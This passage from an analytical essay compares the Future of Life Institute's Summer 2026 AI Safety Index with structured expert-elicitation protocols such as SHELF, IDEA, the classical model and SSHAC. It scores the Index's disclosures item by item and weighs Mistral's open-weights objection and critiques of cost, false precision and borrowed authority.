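| SHELF | Facilitated discussion | The group agrees on one distribution | Yes, for use in the discussion | No explicit step |
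| The Authority's Delphi | Anonymous summaries only | Mathematical, after a fixed number of rounds | Yes, usually published | No explicit step |
| Classical model | None required | Performance weights | Yes, usually published | Calibration questions |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Equal or performance weights | Yes, for use in the discussion | Organisers may screen experts by past performance |
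| MRC protocol | None | Equal weights | Yes | Internal and external review |

The protocols give little guidance on choosing experts. Soares and colleagues write that, apart from the need to minimise conflicts of interest, very little is known about what makes a good expert. They recommend a systematic search that brings in as many relevant perspectives as possible.

They also decline to name a best protocol, because there is "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing one over another. Abigail Colson, one of the authors, had co-written the cross-validation study of performance weights, but that study compared ways of weighting the same answers, not whole protocols. The publishers of an index that used IDEA could therefore say that they had followed a recognised procedure, but not that research had shown it to be the best.

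People often document elicitations badly. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the British body that assesses new medicines. Twenty-three of the submissions used some form of expert elicitation, covering 173 quantities in total, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

Reporting standards are meant to prevent this. ACCORD, which Gattrell and colleagues published in 2024, is a 35-item checklist for biomedical studies that use Delphi or other consensus methods. Researchers should report how they recruited the panel, what they counted as consensus and whether they decided this in advance, what feedback panellists received, and how many answered in each round. The checklist makes omissions easy to spot, but following it doesn't ensure that a study is good.

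### Cooke's four principles

SSHAC studies rely on process because nobody can test the final answer. Cooke thinks organisers should at least test the experts. This is one of four principles that Cooke proposes for the scientific use of expert judgement:

- Open to scrutiny: reviewers can inspect all the data and methods, including each expert's answers, and reproduce the result.
- Empirical control: organisers check experts' quantitative judgements against measured values.
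- Neutrality: the scoring and weighting encourage experts to state their true opinions.
- Fairness: organisers don't prejudge the experts before seeing how they perform.

Organisers can allow scrutiny without telling the public who gave which answer. Studies that use the classical model usually list the experts and publish the answers without naming who gave each one.

The case for empirical control depends on evidence that testing experts helps. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reports that weighting experts by their test performance did better than weighting them equally on unseen questions in 45 of 62 studies. But short tests are unreliable. Suppose one expert is perfectly calibrated, while another's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. According to Cooke, the overconfident expert would still score higher on calibration 24% of the time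 with five questions and 14% with ten. A safety index can apply empirical control only to the facts and forecasts behind a grade.

A plain average is fair in Cooke's sense but not quite neutral, because a reviewer can move the result further by exaggerating. Suppose six reviewers give a company a B (3.0), and a seventh thinks it deserves a C (2.0). An honest C makes the average 2.86, a B-, while an exaggerated F (0.0) lowers it to 2.57, a C+. Nobody outside the Institute would notice the exaggeration, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. With a median, the company would get a B either way.

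### The Summer 2026 Index, item by item

The table compares these requirements with what the Future of Life Institute discloses in its Summer 2026 report. "Not shown" means the report doesn't say whether the Institute met the requirement.

| Requirement | What the report discloses | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Named experts and selection criteria | Seven names with biographies, chosen for expertise and lack of conflicts | Yes |
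| Documented conflicts of interest | A general statement that there are none, without individual declarations | Partly |
| A range of views | A mix of disciplines and regions, but nothing about opinions on AI risk | Partly |
| A sponsor that stays out of the study | The Institute selects the indicators, evidence and reviewers | No |
| A procedure fixed in advance | The steps, but not when the Institute decided on them | Not shown |
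| Published evidence | The grading sheets and survey answers | Yes |
| Training or a trial run | Nothing | Not shown |
| Private first judgements | Each reviewer gave grades, but may or may not have conferred | Not shown |
| Recorded reasons | Some anonymous comments | Partly |
| A stated rule for combining grades | Averages within domains, then across them | Yes |
| Number of grades behind each score | Nothing | No |
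| Visible disagreement | No individual grades or measure of spread | No |
| Reproducible results | Domain grades as letters only | No |
| Tests of the reviewers | Nothing | Not shown |
| Independent review of the process | Nothing | Not shown |
| A record of changes | Two new indicators and one new reviewer, but not the two who left | Partly |

The Index does well on evidence because anyone can read what the reviewers read, which wasn't possible for many of the medicine submissions. It is weakest in showing how the reviewers got from the evidence to a grade.

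The report's summary says that reviewers provided written justifications for their grades, but its methods section says only that they could provide brief ones. A company that received a D therefore can't tell whether every reviewer who graded it had to give a reason.

Readers also cannot reproduce the results. From Anthropic's six letter grades and the Institute's cut-offs, they can work out only that the company's overall score is between 2.55 and 2.90, a range that includes both a C+ and a B-. The numerical domain scores would show which grade is correct.

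The Institute calls its seven graders an independent review panel, but in a SSHAC study they would be the evaluators, and nobody in the report is assigned to review them. An outside reader of the draft might have caught errors such as a sentence that introduces nine companies as eight, or the two different grades for OpenAI.

The Institute may well have collected conflict declarations or asked reviewers not to confer, even though the report mentions neither. If so, it could meet several more of these requirements simply by saying so.

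### Mistral's complaint

Mistral scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the Index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run and modify the models themselves. It argues that customers can then add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies privately decide what is safe for everyone is a risk too.

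A protocol could deal with a complaint about how the Institute combined the grades. If Mistral suspected that one hostile reviewer had pulled down its average, a published spread would show any outlier. If the company suspected that reviewers had followed a famous colleague, their private first grades would show what they thought beforehand. A second panel could check whether the result depended on the choice of reviewers.

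But Mistral is objecting to what the Index grades. One of the nine indicators for current harms is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that publishes its weights has little control over this. Whether it should lose marks depends on how much one fears misuse and values openness. Even if seven reviewers agreed completely after a well-run discussion, Mistral could still reasonably reject their answer.

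Mistral's F may still be deserved. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of major models, yet Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a C- for current harms and DeepSeek a D-. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and improve its weak safety benchmark results, and Mistral could do both while still publishing weights. Even if its current-harms grade rose from an F to a B, its overall score would be between 0.71 and 0.83, which is a D-.

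Mistral's argument about power is harder to dismiss, because the Institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms that its current-harms domain doesn't fully capture. An index could therefore penalise a company for the risks of openness without crediting it for reducing concentration of power.

A protocol can't settle how to weigh the two, but it can make sure that reviewers consider the argument. Following SSHAC practice, the Institute could invite a proponent of open weights to present the case and answer questions before the reviewers grade anyone. The reviewers would then write down why they accepted or rejected it. They could also give each open-weight developer a second grade that ignores the fine-tuning indicator. The Institute can't calculate this grade itself, because reviewers grade whole domains.

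### Cost, false precision and borrowed authority

A Level 3 SSHAC study has three workshops, at least four formal working meetings and a project manager who spends at least half their time on it. That may be reasonable for a nuclear power plant, but it would be excessive for an index that comes out every six months and isn't used to license anything. Soares and colleagues recommend structured elicitation only for decisions important enough to justify the time and money.

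The levels answer this objection well. A Level 1 study needs only about two peer reviewers. For the Index, the reviewers could check the plan before staff collect evidence, the grading sheets before the panel sees them, and the draft report before publication. If this took each reviewer three days, it would add six days of work to an edition. Publishing the domain scores, the spread of grades and the number of graders would take almost no time, since the Institute must already have the grades.

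The burden on the graders is a more serious problem, because a procedure that leads half the panel to quit could make the grades worse. It makes sense to start with the disclosures and the outside review, which require almost no work from the graders.

False precision is already a problem for the Index. A score of 2.66 looks like a measurement, and a company can drop a grade over a few hundredths of a point. Axios reported that reviewers had graded 37 indicators, when they had graded only six domains. Adding rounds, weights and corrections could worsen the problem by making the scores look more scientific.

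*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) criticises risk assessments that reduce uncertainty to a single estimate, because this hides the possible range and the assumptions behind the estimate. Structured elicitation can reduce this problem, because most protocols ask experts for ranges and SSHAC requires the final model to show them. However, Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods can make the final range too narrow. An index that held a discussion and then published only the agreed grade would look more certain than it does now but have less justification for that certainty.

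Even a range can be too precise. Kutej and Rass separate ordinary uncertainty from ignorance, where people know too little to give a meaningful probability or range. Reviewers may be in that position when a company discloses nothing about its internal testing. They could give it an F for secrecy, but "not enough evidence to grade" would describe the testing itself more honestly. The Institute would have to keep these two judgements separate, or companies could avoid bad grades by staying silent.

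The third objection is that a formal procedure lends authority to what are still a few people's opinions. The Future of Life Institute writes that it chose leading experts so that the scores would rest on "authoritative judgements". Axios points out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share significant concerns. Following the IDEA protocol would probably make the panel's grades more consistent, but it would not change the panel's view of AI risk. Readers might assume that a respected protocol had removed this bias.

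This objection also applies in part to official guidance. SSHAC studies need highly regarded peer reviewers partly because their endorsement reassures the public and the regulator. But the closure letter specifically addresses whether the evaluators followed the process and whether they justified and documented their technical choices. The regulator can read the same record and still reject the study.

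An index could limit its claims in the same way. Its peer reviewers could confirm that the panel saw the relevant evidence, graded privately and gave reasons, and state that they had not judged whether the grades were right. The Institute could also recruit one or two qualified reviewers who are less worried about catastrophic risk. If their grades were similar to the panel's for risk assessment but much higher for existential safety, readers would learn that the existential safety grades depend more on the panel's view of AI risk.
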